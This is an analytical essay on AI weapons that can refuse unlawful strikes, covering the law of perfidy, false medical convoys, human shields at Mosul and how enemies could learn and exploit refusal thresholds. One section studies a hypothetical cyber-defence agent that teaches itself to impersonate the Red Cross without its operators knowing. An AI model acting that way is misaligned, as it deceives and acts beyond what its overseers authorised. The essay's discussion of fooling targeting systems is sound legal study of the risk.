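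They are more cautious about a suspicious order to launch nuclear weapons. They recommend a passive refusal, because strategic decisions should remain with people. This also limits what a deceiver can achieve, since a commander who sees through the trick can repeat the order. But a commander determined to break the law can repeat it too, so a passive refusal won't stop them. They also think checks are most useful high in the chain of command, because an order is harder to intercept once it has gone out to several launch sites.

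### What a refusal does to the commander

Holland Michel objects that stopping people from breaking the law is not the same as enabling them to obey it. Compliance connects what a person intends with what the law requires. If a commander orders an illegal strike and the weapon refuses, the result may look lawful, but the commander has neither followed the law nor broken it. Holland Michel calls this "some third thing" and thinks the problem grows as refusal systems follow the law more closely, because they leave people less room to choose compliance. Such weapons might fail to meet widely accepted standards for the lawful use of autonomous weapons.

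The objection is weaker against MinAI than against a machine that assesses every order. A commander who attacks a depot without knowing that an ambulance has just arrived intends a lawful strike, and an abort serves that intention. Choosing a weapon that can abort is also one way to meet the duty to cancel an attack when the target turns out to be protected.

The objection has more force when the commander means to hit the clinic. Even then, the patients gain far more from the refusal than the commander loses. But if nobody reads the log, an officer who tried to commit a war crime stays in command and may use a different weapon next time. Giving commanders back the choice to comply with the law is a reason to include an override like Arkin's, but it would also let them choose to attack the clinic.

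*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) gives a different reason why human choice matters. The law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not require them to, and Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity. They worry that autonomous weapons would always use as much force as the law allows. An abort function does not add to that problem, because a commander can still decide not to attack. The governor's obligations might add to it, because a robot that is obliged to fire and not prohibited from firing will attack unless a person steps in.

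### Tests and weapons in service

Arkin's governor ran only in simulation, with hypothetical weapon data, and its designers assumed that robots would become able to identify targets accurately. In the published trial of the software that explains the rules to operators, an experimenter played an untrained user, and the team checked that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. The trial does not show whether commanders under pressure would use an override wisely.

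The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) lists abort mechanisms among the ways to build the law of war into a weapon, but the new American combat drones it describes depend mainly on human approval. Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind, two software packages that fly these drones, propose actions but do not authorise lethal force. Hivemind also has independent monitors that keep its behaviour within preset limits. Engineers could perhaps add one for protected signs, but the paper does not describe one. Grimal and Pollard say the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can already make rudimentary distinctions between targets, though finding the right ship is a different task from aborting because a protected one has appeared.

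Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that adds MinAI to an existing weapon to review the weapon's legality again, because the change alters how it works. The United States has a similar policy. Reviewers could use this review to test the weapon with fake emblems that appear late, as well as with real ones.

They would also have to check who wrote the rules. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that states may rely too heavily on industry to make military AI lawful by design. In February 2026 one of the new drones, the YFQ-44A Fury, switched mid-flight from one company's software to another's. If only one package aborted for protected signs, or if the two recognised different signs, the aircraft could refuse a strike before the switch and carry it out afterwards.

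## A false medical convoy and the law against faking protection

A convoy drives along a contested highway. The defenders' surveillance AI classifies it as medical because the vehicles send humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The AI recommends holding fire, and the weapons control system accepts the recommendation. Minutes later, the uncrewed vehicles release loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target), which cause casualties among the defenders.

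Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei made up this scenario for *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), a Lieber Institute article, to ask whether tricking a machine this way is perfidy. A fake red cross on a rocket launcher may save the launcher from one air raid. The false convoy is more dangerous, because the AI's refusal lets the convoy get close enough to attack. Whether a deceiver attacks or only hides also matters a great deal in law.

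### What makes a deception perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to believe that the law of war entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that trust. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian, and posing as United Nations or neutral personnel.

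The convoy's codes invite the defenders to trust that the vehicles are legally protected, since armies may not attack medical transports. If the codes had instead identified the vehicles as the defenders' own supply lorries, the trick might have worked just as well. But it would not have been perfidy, because the law of war is not why soldiers spare their own lorries.

The intent to betray has to come from people. White and colleagues look for that intent in the people who designed, deployed or directed the vehicles, and they limit their argument to deliberate deception.

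Article 37 also does not cover attacks that only damage objects, as Todd Huntley, a retired US Navy lawyer, notes in *Israeli Hostage Rescue Mission and Perfidy* (2024). If the convoy's drones destroyed radars and uncrewed vehicles but hurt nobody, the same deception would not breach Article 37. That could exempt a lot of deception in a war fought increasingly between machines.

The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. Both are bound by customary law, which forbids perfidy that kills or wounds, but neither accepts that custom also forbids perfidy that leads only to capture. The ICRC thinks it does. Huntley and the legal scholar Michael Schmitt agree with the two governments. The US military's law of war manual discusses perfidious killing only in wars between states. Most experts also apply the ban to wars against armed groups, as does the Rome Statute, the treaty that created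 the International Criminal Court (ICC).

### If the convoy only hides

Suppose the vehicles carry ammunition and send the false codes only to get past the defenders' missiles. The AI still wrongly refuses a lawful strike, but Article 37 does not apply because the convoy has not killed, injured or captured anyone.

Article 38 may apply instead. It bans improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and the other signs and signals that the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol provide for. It also bans deliberate misuse of other protective signs, such as the flag of truce, and any unauthorised use of the UN emblem. A breach does not require anyone to be hurt or deceived, so an ammunition lorry marked with a red cross breaches Article 38 as soon as it sets out. The ban on misusing the red cross is older than the Protocol and also appears in the US manual.

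Article 39 prohibits an army from using a neutral state's flags, uniforms or military insignia at all in an armed conflict. It also prohibits using the enemy's during an attack, or to "shield, favour, protect or impede military operations". Kwik and Wiese (2025), in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?*, also present a narrower view, under which the ban on enemy insignia applies only when an army uses them to support an attack.

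Many deceptions are lawful. Article 37 permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without exploiting a legal protection, and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples.

Posing as a civilian is harder to classify. It is perfidy if it leads to a killing, but Article 38 does not mention civilian clothes or vehicles. Kwik and Wiese think a purely defensive civilian disguise is probably permissible because it resembles camouflage. In its commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC supports a broader ban and rejects the idea that there is any "permitted perfidy". Huntley replies that the drafters chose not to give civilian clothing the same broad wording they used for enemy uniforms.

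| What the vehicles do | If they then kill enemy soldiers | If they only hide |
|---|---|---|
| Display a red cross | Perfidy and misuse of the emblem | Misuse of the emblem |
| Pose as civilian lorries | Perfidy | Probably no breach of Articles 37 to 39 |
| Carry the enemy's markings | Breach of Article 39 | Breach on the broad view, none on the narrow one |
| Use camouflage or decoys | Lawful ruse | Lawful ruse |

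For an AI that can refuse orders, the civilian lorry that only hides is the most awkward of these cases. An enemy who wants to cause false refusals does not need a red cross. It can put a rocket launcher in an ordinary lorry, and the rules on deception probably allow this as long as nobody attacks from under the disguise. (A separate duty to keep military equipment away from civilians, where feasible, may restrict where the lorry can park.)

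The three cues that fooled the AI in the scenario also differ in legal status. The Protocol provides for radio and electronic signals that identify medical transports, so a false code may well breach Article 38. It is less clear whether a forged match in a register does, because lawyers have not settled which kinds of data count as a protected sign. Driving like an evacuation is not a sign in law, so a convoy that fooled the AI only by the way it moved, and never attacked, would probably break none of the three articles.

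### Can a machine be "led to believe"?

Article 37's ban on perfidy covers acts that lead an adversary "to believe" that protection is due. An AI that classifies a convoy as medical has computed a probability, which on a strict reading is not a belief. Perfidy would then require deceiving a person, so the ban would not cover an attack that fooled only software.

White and colleagues prefer a functional reading. They ask whether the attacker simulated protection, aimed the deception at the enemy's system, induced it to show the restraint the law requires, and then exploited that restraint to harm people. They argue that the ban exists to keep signals of protection reliable, so it should not matter whether a person or a machine receives the signal.

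The two readings often lead to the same result. If an officer sees the word "medical" on a screen and holds fire, the convoy has deceived a person through a machine, which is perfidy under both. The readings differ when the AI withholds fire and no person reviews the decision. A commander who never knew about the convoy had no belief about it, which weakens the argument that the commander was deceived by trusting the system.

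The functional reading better fits the treaty's purpose, and a state that signed the Protocol should follow it, but it is a weaker basis for a criminal conviction. The Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. The ICC's definition of treacherous killing also requires the victims to be people whose trust the attacker invited, and soldiers asleep in a trench when the convoy's drones arrive had no chance to trust the convoy.

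Huntley raises a similar issue about an operation that did not use AI. On 8 June 2024 Israeli forces freed four hostages in Nuseirat, in Gaza, after two police teams had driven in hidden in civilian lorries. Palestinian officials put the death toll at 274, and Israeli officials said it was under 100. Huntley argues that the disguise was mainly meant to deceive people along the route, whom the teams did not harm, and that the guards they killed would not have mistaken armed men breaking down a door for civilians. If this argument is right, an attacker who fools a sensor at the roadside and kills soldiers further on could similarly argue that the disguise did not deceive the soldiers who were killed.

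The functional reading also needs careful wording. An army must treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, so an enemy could induce lawful restraint by jamming a camera until the AI is unsure. Jamming does not imitate any protected sign, and armies have long regarded it as ordinary electronic warfare. White and colleagues exclude jamming by requiring the attacker to simulate protection. They would include signals that look like noise to a person but that the AI classifies as a medical convoy, if the attacker designed them to do so. Prosecutors would then need to prove what the designers intended, which White and colleagues expect to require access to the attacker's system and knowledge of how it was built.

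### The compliance paradox

The paper argues that the law would create a compliance paradox if tricking a machine did not count as perfidy. The more faithfully an army built its AI to respect protected status, the more an enemy would gain by faking that status. The army would then have a reason to make its AI ignore medical signals, which would harm real patients.

Unlike a soldier, an AI doesn't feel pity at the sight of a wounded person, so a deceiver can't exploit its emotions. But if a system always follows the same rule, an enemy can probe it to find out exactly what makes it hold fire, then copy the trick across a whole fleet of vehicles. Using many human deceivers is harder, because each one has to be willing to take the risk.

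In the earlier strike example, disguises that worked 80% of the time made the system refuse 160 of 200 lawful orders. If better recognition of medical signals raised that rate to 95%, the system would spare more real ambulances, but it would also wrongly refuse 190 of the 200 orders.

The paradox holds when a system becomes more compliant by reacting more readily to signs of protection, but it is not inevitable. A system that also checked whether a convoy had left from a hospital might spare more real ambulances and fewer false ones, because it would have better evidence (a higher d′). White and colleagues call for systems that resist exploitation without giving up the protections the law requires.

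Classifying a false medical convoy as perfidy gives the victim a legal complaint, but the incentive to ignore medical signals remains unless the ban stops enemies from faking them.

### A defensive AI that learns to pose as the Red Cross

An AI might also discover this kind of deception by itself. Kwik and Wiese consider software that defends a military computer network and learns by trial and error, with a goal such as minimising the number of successful attacks. Such an agent can often set up decoys, such as a fake system that appears to belong to someone else. It might find from past data that attackers hit systems linked to the ICRC less often, or read online that the ICRC's status gives "protection". If it disguises its own network as the ICRC's and attacks decline, it will repeat the disguise because doing so achieved its goal.

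This case is also hypothetical, but each step uses abilities that such agents already have or that developers are working on. If opponents ignored the ICRC's protected status, the disguise would not reduce attacks and the agent would have no reason to keep it. An agent can therefore learn to use the disguise only against opponents who respect the law, and it will learn fastest against those whose own AI always refuses to attack the Red Cross.

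Nobody ordered the deception, and the operators may not know about it. Kwik and Wiese conclude that it would still breach Article 38, because the ban on misusing the emblem is absolute. A breach requires no intent, harm or successful deception, so it doesn't matter whether the fake fools a human analyst or another AI. This argument is convincing for the red cross but less so for the flag of truce or the emblem of cultural property, because *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* bans misuse of those two only when it is deliberate. Lawyers still dispute whether a web domain, a numerical network address or the data attached to a message can count as an emblem.

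Kwik and Wiese suggest training such agents further with human supervision, so that they never imitate certain domains, signs and addresses. They concede this is technically hard, since an agent can take a huge number of actions. They also recommend digital emblems that carry a certificate, which an agent would be very unlikely to forge.

### The Red Cross bib in Colombia

On 2 July 2008 the Colombian military freed 15 hostages, including the politician Ingrid Betancourt, from the FARC, a guerrilla army. According to a CNN account in Opinio Juris' *Permissible Ruse or Perfidy* (2008), agents inside the FARC told their comrades that an "international mission" was coming to visit the hostages. An unmarked white helicopter then landed in the jungle to collect them. The soldiers posing as the mission also captured the guerrillas who came aboard with the hostages.

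At least one member of the team wore the Red Cross emblem. President Álvaro Uribe admitted this two weeks later and apologised to the ICRC. He said that an officer had panicked on seeing so many guerrillas as the helicopter was about to land, and had disobeyed orders by putting on a bib with the emblem. But a video made public on 4 August showed a soldier wearing the emblem while the team took photographs before the operation began, Human Rights Watch (2008) reported. The ICRC then spoke of "what appears to have been a deliberate misuse", according to Swissinfo's *ICRC “deplores” improper use of emblem*.

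The misuse of the emblem was clearly unlawful. ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem* cites Mark Ellis of the International Bar Association, who said it could be a war crime and could endanger aid workers. It is less clear whether the operation as a whole was perfidy. Its planners used the guerrillas' trust in a neutral mission to capture some of them, which fits the wording of Article 37. But this was a war inside one country, where the Protocol does not apply directly, and governments disagree about whether customary law forbids capture by perfidy. The team also freed 15 people, which may help explain why critics mostly objected to the bib and said little about the fake mission.

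Uribe indicated that the man who wore the bib would face no official sanction. The ICRC stayed in Colombia.

### The hospital raid in Jenin

In late January 2024, twelve armed Israelis in civilian clothes, several of them dressed as medical staff, entered the Ibn Sina Hospital in Jenin, in the West Bank. They killed Mohammed Jalamneh, whom Israel described as a Hamas commander planning an imminent attack, and two brothers from the armed group Islamic Jihad. One of the brothers, Basel Al-Ghazzawi, was partly paralysed and receiving treatment there. The hospital's director said the team shot all three as they slept.

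The Jerusalem Post reported that UN experts said the disguise appeared to be perfidy and that killing a defenceless patient was a separate war crime. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, also thought the disguise violated the ban.

Schmitt does not think this is obvious. In *The Ibn Sina Hospital Raid and International Humanitarian Law* (2024), he points out that the team kept carrying a wheelchair after drawing its weapons, which suggests it planned to take Jalamneh away alive. In his view, customary law does not forbid Israel to capture someone by perfidy. He adds that the video shows the team with weapons drawn on its way to the third floor, by which point no observer could have mistaken them for doctors. He also notes that the law bans misuse of protected emblems such as the red cross, but not pretending to be medical staff in itself.

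The wheelchair is reasonable evidence that the team wanted the option of capturing Jalamneh. It doesn't show that capture was the only plan, and Schmitt admits that he is speculating. His point about the drawn weapons depends on when the ban starts to apply. He would apply it once the team entered the hospital to search for its targets, so a disguise that got armed men through the door comes very close to breaking the ban even on his own test. The drawn weapons also could have warned only people who were awake to see them. Schmitt concludes that the public facts don't settle whether the raid was lawful.

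An AI guarding the hospital entrance would have faced much the same problem as the people there. Medical clothing is good evidence that someone is medical staff, even though it is not an emblem, and a system that ignored it would endanger real doctors and nurses.

### The white plane and the boat

On 2 September 2025 US forces killed 11 people on a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. Two of them survived the first strike and died in a second. In January 2026 Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the aircraft had no military markings and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. It flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it, and the boat turned back towards Venezuela before the strike. The aircraft was broadcasting a military identity by radio. The Philadelphia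 Inquirer's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian aircraft* (2026) reports that an official told The Washington Post the military had not painted the aircraft specially for this strike.

Huntley, who had defended the Israeli rescuers' disguise, thought this one was unlawful even if the government was at war with drug cartels, as it claimed. He told reporters that such an aircraft may carry weapons for self-defence, but may not use its civilian appearance to gain an enemy's trust and then attack. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, also considered it a war crime if the disguise had kept the crew from realising that they should flee or surrender.

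*Perfidious planes?* (2026), a post on Lawfire, a Duke University blog, argues that nobody has shown an intent to betray the boat crew's trust. Anyone trying to pass an aircraft off as civilian would be unlikely to broadcast a military identity. The New York Times had also reported in September that the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft following them. If so, the paint had not misled them into thinking it was civilian. The Pentagon said all its aircraft go through a process to ensure they comply with the law of armed conflict.

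An analysis for the legal site Just Security rejects the government's claim that there was an armed conflict. It concludes that the law on perfidy did not apply, and that the strikes were unlawful killings whatever colour the plane was. Even in a war, it adds, the attack would probably not have been perfidy, because US forces had no need to trick people who could neither escape nor fight back. But the attack might then have broken the rule that only military aircraft may carry out attacks. Most of the manuals the analysis cites require military aircraft to carry military markings.

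The evidence that the crew had recognised the plane is the best answer to the charge of perfidy, although it comes from a single source. The radio signal is weaker evidence, because the crew probably had no equipment to receive it. However, a machine that read the signal would have classified the plane as military, while a person or camera relying on the paint might have taken it for a civilian one. Because the same aircraft can mislead some sensors and not others, an AI that relies on a single kind of signal is easier to deceive than one that compares several.

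The military has since used recognisable aircraft for these strikes, including Reaper drones. The change may reflect legal worries, but some officials had also objected to exposing a secret aircraft for the sake of a small boat. The strikes continue, and one on 30 November 2026 killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

### How far the ban deters

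Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired US Army officer, thinks the ban deters less than it could. In *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023), he explains that perfidy is a crime only if it succeeds. A prosecutor must prove that the accused killed or injured someone (or, for parties to the Protocol, captured someone) by exploiting that person's respect for the law. Prosecutions are so rare that nobody knows how directly the deception must cause the harm.

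If the defenders saw through the false convoy and destroyed it before it fired, no perfidy would have taken place, even though those who sent it had tried to commit it. Corn would close this gap by making attempted perfidy an offence. He accepts that prosecutions would still be rare, and expects more benefit from the stronger emphasis on commanders' duty to prevent such conduct. The proposal is sensible, because even a failed trick teaches soldiers to distrust ambulances. But it would not help much with the false refusals that matter most here. Corn is concerned with deceivers who mean to inflict immediate harm, whereas someone who hides a launcher in a civilian lorry may only want to protect the launcher.

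Armies also value disguise. Huntley cites a survey of more than 50 cases in which soldiers operated in civilian clothes or irregular uniforms. With two notable exceptions, states tended to treat those they caught as spies, not war criminals. In 1972 a US Navy commando dressed as a fisherman rescued a pilot behind enemy lines, and later received the Medal of Honor. Huntley considers most such missions lawful, and they give armies a reason to keep the ban narrow.

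The ban on faking protection probably works best for the red cross. The rule is simple, a breach is easy to photograph, and even a popular government had to apologise when it was caught. An army that fakes the emblem also puts its own medics at risk, because the enemy may stop respecting the emblem. These pressures do little to restrain a group that has no medics to protect or does not care about its reputation.

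Machines could make a breach easier to prove, because a false medical code has to be stored somewhere in a vehicle's software, and investigators who captured the vehicle might find it. White and colleagues expect a government to reply that the system learned the trick by itself. That defence would not excuse the state under Article 38, but it could leave prosecutors with no individual who intended the deception. States could weaken this defence by requiring designers to block an agent from using protected identities before it starts learning. A missing block would then be evidence of recklessness or intent.

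## Human shields and a machine with a known limit

The false convoy carried no patients, so a closer look would have exposed it. An enemy can also stop a machine with real civilians. If fighters hold a family on the ground floor of a building and shoot from the roof, an AI that detects the family is correct. The law may require it to refuse to attack, even though that is what the fighters want. A human shield is a civilian whose presence fighters use to protect a military target from attack. Iraqi and allied forces encountered thousands of human shields in the battle for Mosul, in northern Iraq, between October 2016 and July 2017.

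### How shielding worked in Mosul

Iraqi forces, with air support from a US-led coalition, set out to retake Mosul from Islamic State (IS). As they advanced, IS forced villagers into the city and then from one district to the next. Amnesty International's *At Any Cost* (2017) cites residents who said fighters had welded front doors shut with families inside. IS also killed people who tried to leave. The UN mission in Iraq's *Report on the Protection of Civilians* (2017) records that on 1 June 2017 IS shot at least 163 civilians as they fled towards Iraqi lines, reportedly because it wanted to use them as shields.

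Shielding sometimes delayed an attack, in one case in west Mosul by about a day. On 5 March 2017 IS put 51 civilians on the ground floor of a house there, and reportedly moved them later to the front line. UNAMI's sources said Iraqi troops stopped firing when they saw civilians. The next afternoon the troops reached the house and brought out 48 people alive, including three children they had wounded with breaching explosives.

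Restraint on a larger scale led to far heavier losses for the attackers. In east Mosul, Iraq's prime minister expected the elite Counter-Terrorism Service to fight its way in without relying on close air support. Amnesty International cites estimates from confidential sources that 4,000 to 6,000 of the Service's 8,000 troops were dead or wounded by the end. For west Mosul, the government made up for these losses largely with federal police, who had two to six weeks of training, and the attackers used much more artillery, rockets and air power. UNAMI recorded 29 civilian deaths from air strikes in the eastern phase and 461 in the western one.

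The two phases differed in more than restraint, since West Mosul includes the tightly packed Old City and the IS fighters there had no way out. The counts are also minimums. Associated Press' *9,000 plus died in battle with Islamic State group for Mosul* puts civilian deaths at 9,000 to 11,000, with at least 3,200 killed by Iraqi or coalition forces. VOA reported from the same investigation that IS killed roughly another third and that nobody could tell which side was responsible for the rest. Still, much of the harm from restraint in the east seems to have fallen on soldiers, and civilians in the west seem to have been harmed by the lack of restraint once too few trained soldiers were left.

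### Civilians the attacker could not see

The deadliest known air strike of the battle killed civilians the attackers did not know were there. On 17 March 2017, a coalition aircraft dropped one 500-pound guided bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district to kill two snipers on its second floor. *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017), from the US military's inquiry, found that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16–20% of the building. But it set off explosives that IS had stored there, which were more than four times as powerful as the bomb, and the house collapsed. The inquiry counted 101 civilians dead inside and four next door, with 36 more people unaccounted for.

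Iraqi troops had watched the area for three days and had not seen the civilians go in. Isler concluded that they had sheltered there voluntarily, at a neighbour's invitation, after IS threw them out of their homes. Witnesses told the UN that IS had forced at least 140 people into a house in the area and put snipers on the roof. The accounts differ on whether these people were human shields, though Isler accepts that the fighters knew they were inside.

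An AI with a strict limit on civilian deaths would have approved this strike, because it would have estimated close to zero deaths. Shields protect a target only if the attacker can detect them. Two weeks later the coalition's spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, said IS was now "smuggling civilians into buildings so we won't see them". He said IS wanted to bait the coalition into attacking and use the public outcry to deter later attacks (Cronk, 2017, *ISIS Hostage-Taking Caught on Video; Mosul Deaths Go To Formal Investigation*). A surveillance video from 29 March showed fighters forcing civilians into a building and then shooting from it. The coalition knew of at least three such cases, according to Stars and Stripes' *US-led coalition adjusts tactics to counter Islamic State*.

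The coalition had an obvious interest in this explanation. Just Security's *ISIS Tactic of "Baiting" US-Coalition to Kill Civilians* points out that the Pentagon had described a similar tactic at Manbij, in Syria, in 2016. In Mosul, IS may have been reacting to faster strikes. According to Stars and Stripes' *CENTCOM surveillance footage shows ISIS using human shields*, officials had sped up strikes by letting commanders closer to the front call them in, and IS apparently exploited the change by packing its fighting positions with civilians. An enemy facing an AI that can refuse orders could show it civilians to stop an attack or hide them to provoke one.

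### What the law asks of each side

Article 28 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) forbids using protected persons to make a place immune from military operations, but it mainly covers people in the hands of a foreign power. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids parties from using the presence or directing the movements of any civilians to shield military objectives. The Rome Statute makes the use of human shields a war crime in wars between states, but does not list it as a crime in other wars, such as the one in Mosul, and Iraq has not joined the Statute. The ICRC regards the ban itself as customary law in both kinds of war.

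Under Article 51(8), the enemy's violation does not release the attacker from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions. An AI therefore has to count the family on the ground floor even though the enemy committed a crime by putting them there.

The fighters on the roof do not become immune from attack either, and an attack on them is lawful if it meets the usual tests of precautions and proportionality. A machine that refused whenever it saw a human shield would go beyond what the law requires, and would grant the immunity that Article 51(7) prohibits anyone from gaining by using human shields.

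### Do shields count for less?

Lawyers agree that people forced to act as human shields remain civilians, but they disagree about volunteers. Adil Haque, a law professor, sets out the positions in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*. The ICRC thinks volunteers take a direct part in hostilities, and so lose their protection, only if they physically obstruct an attack, such as by blocking a road. Other experts would include volunteers who create only a legal obstacle, by making the expected harm excessive. Haque's own view is narrower than the ICRC's.

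The US Defense Department has changed its position on how harm to human shields counts in judging proportionality. Its June 2015 manual seemed to say that harm to shields, even unwilling ones, could never make an attack disproportionate. After criticism, the department accepted in the December 2016 version that it could. The revised manual also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to shields, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* reports. But it lets commanders consider the defender's responsibility when the shields are volunteers, which in practice means giving less weight to harm to them. *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism* interprets the revision as a possible legal basis for using force more aggressively against those who hide behind shields.

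Under British doctrine, an enemy's unlawful conduct "may be taken into account" when judging whether civilian losses were proportionate. Haque thinks this guidance is meant for courts reviewing a past attack and does not allow commanders to kill more people in the next one. He mainly argues that proportionality compares only civilian harm and military advantage, and that the defender's crime changes neither. He also rejects the argument that giving less weight to the deaths of human shields would discourage their use, because the law counts only concrete and direct advantages and this deterrent effect is speculative. He is right about the wording of the rule.

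There is a more practical reason for a machine not to discount anyone. Haque cites the scholar Janina Dill, who observes that attackers often cannot know whether people are near a target by choice, let alone whether they mean to protect it. A drone's camera can show warm bodies in a building, but not whether they are volunteers or captives. The 2016 manual did not tell attackers to presume civilian status in cases of doubt, but in July 2023 the US Department of Defense added a duty to presume that people are protected. Under that presumption, a system should nearly always count everyone in full.

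In *Human Shields* (2020), a history of the practice, Neve Gordon and Nicola Perugini make the broader objection that governments use the label to shift blame for civilian deaths from the attacker to the defender. In a city, almost everybody lives near something an army might want to hit, so an attacker can call people shields who have only stayed at home.

Some of what commanders said about Mosul fits this criticism. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition, said in March 2017 that all the moral responsibility for civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria belonged to IS. General Joseph Votel, who testified to Congress the next day, accepted that the coalition bore some of it. The "human shield" label was accurate for thousands of people in Mosul, since UN and Amnesty investigators documented the forced marches and the welded doors. But it does not explain the attackers' choice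 of weapons. Amnesty International attributed 45 attacks that killed at least 426 civilians to Iraqi or coalition forces, and concluded that these forces had failed to adapt even after weeks of digging bodies out of collapsed buildings. If a targeting system had a "shield" category that lowered the civilian count, officers in a hurry would have a reason to apply it to everyone in the building.

### A limit of ten

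Suppose an AI refuses any strike on a rocket launcher if it expects more than 10 civilian deaths. The enemy has 20 launchers, each in a building where a strike would kill everyone inside. The enemy works out the limit by watching which buildings the AI spares, then puts 11 captives beside each launcher. These numbers are invented. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

| Rule | Captives at each launcher | Launchers struck | Captives killed |
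|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 11 | 20 | 220 |
| Limit of 10, known to the enemy | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit of 30 for the 5 most important launchers, 10 for the rest | 11 | 5 | 55 |
| A person decides, and approves 8 of the 20 | 11 | 8 | 88 |
| Limit of 10, secret, and the enemy guesses too low | 5 | 20 | 100 |

With the known limit, no captive dies in a strike, but every launcher keeps firing, which endangers the attacker's troops and any town within range. If each launcher would go on to kill more than 11 people, the refusals lead to more deaths than the strikes would have.

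The limit is also legally unsound. Killing 11 people to destroy a launcher that is about to hit a crowded town may well be proportionate, so refusing would be a false refusal. Yet the system would allow a strike that killed nine people to destroy a launcher with no rockets left, which would probably be excessive. A commander may also come to read "no more than 10" as permission to kill 10.

A limit that rises with the target's military value, as it did in simulations of Arkin's ethical governor, comes closer to the legal rule of proportionality but is worse for the captives. At first the enemy does not know which launchers matter most to the attacker, and 55 captives die where it guessed wrong. Once it has learned, it can put 31 captives beside each of the five important launchers and 11 beside each of the others. The strikes stop again, but the enemy now holds 320 captives instead of 220.

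If the system refers each case to an officer, the enemy can no longer be certain that 11 captives will be enough to prevent a strike. The officer can ask questions the AI did not consider, such as whether the launcher is about to fire or whether troops could reach it on the ground. The harm then falls partly on the captives and partly on whoever the 12 surviving launchers hit, and the officer is accountable for the choice. But referral takes time. If one team needs half an hour per case, 20 cases take 10 hours, and a mobile launcher can leave in minutes. An enemy that places captives at every site at once can create more cases than the team can review in time, which has the same effect as a refusal.

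Referral can also fail to protect civilians. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that year that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and he approved them all. A referral protects civilians only if the person who receives it has the time, information and legal advice to say no. The United States has recently cut some of that support. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams whose job was to limit civilian harm.

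If the limit is secret, an enemy that guesses too low loses its launchers, but the 100 captives still die, and the secret will not last. If the machine always gives the same answer, an enemy can find any limit between 0 and 100 in at most seven tries by halving the range each time, risking other people's lives to do so. Varying the limit at random helps little. If it moved between 5 and 15 from strike to strike, 16 captives would always be enough to make the machine refuse, and whether 11 people lived would depend on a random draw unrelated to the law.

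A smaller weapon changes the example more than any of these rules. If it would kill only one in five of the people in the building, the system expects about two deaths among 11 captives and approves the strike. The enemy would need 51 people to stop it. That is harder to arrange, though IS did crowd people together in west Mosul, where residents described sheltering in groups of 15 to 100. Nor can a smaller weapon help if the building is full of explosives that nobody has detected. (An enemy that can falsify the data the system counts from may not need any captives at all.)

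### Does restraint invite shielding?

It seems obvious that an army that spares shields encourages their use. The argument is easier to test if it is written out. Let r be the chance that the attacker holds fire, V the value to the enemy of saving its position, P the value of the outcry if the attack goes ahead and kills the captives, and C what shielding costs the enemy in guards, local hatred and the risk of prosecution. The enemy's expected gain from using shields is

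rV + (1 − r)P − C

More restraint (a higher r) raises this gain only if V is greater than P. If P is greater than C, shielding is worthwhile even against an attacker who never holds fire.

IS seems to have valued both outcomes in Mosul. UNAMI concluded that it moved civilians into the fighting both to shield itself from Iraqi forces and to increase civilian casualties. When the attackers began using more firepower in the west of the city, IS kept holding families in its fighting positions and, by the coalition's account, began hiding some of them as bait. This was only one battle, and IS was also running out of territory, so it can't show how IS would have responded to an attacker that was less restrained from the start. But it gives little support to the idea that killing human shields teaches an enemy to stop using them.

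V may well be greater than P for an enemy that cares about its reputation or depends on local people, and the argument is stronger. A group that only wants to keep a launcher will take more captives if captives reliably save launchers. The known limit of 10 is the extreme case, because r jumps from 0 to 1 with the eleventh person.

Research from Afghanistan addresses another part of the calculation, how restraint disadvantages the army that practises it. In 2009 the commander of NATO forces, General Stanley McChrystal, tightened the rules on air strikes against homes, and many soldiers complained that this put them in danger. NATO called the approach "courageous restraint". In *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, Felter and Shapiro (2017) argue that avoiding harm to civilians helps a force win, because such harm turns the population against it.

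Jacob Shapiro, a Princeton political scientist and former naval officer, had given numbers for this in an earlier talk in Washington that RFE/RL reported. In an average Afghan district, avoiding two incidents that caused civilian casualties meant about one fewer attack over the next six weeks. In Helmand Province, avoiding 10 average incidents meant six fewer attacks on American personnel and one fewer American casualty. One likely reason, according to *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties* (Foreign Affairs, 2017), is that civilians decide whom to give information to partly by who has been killing their neighbours.

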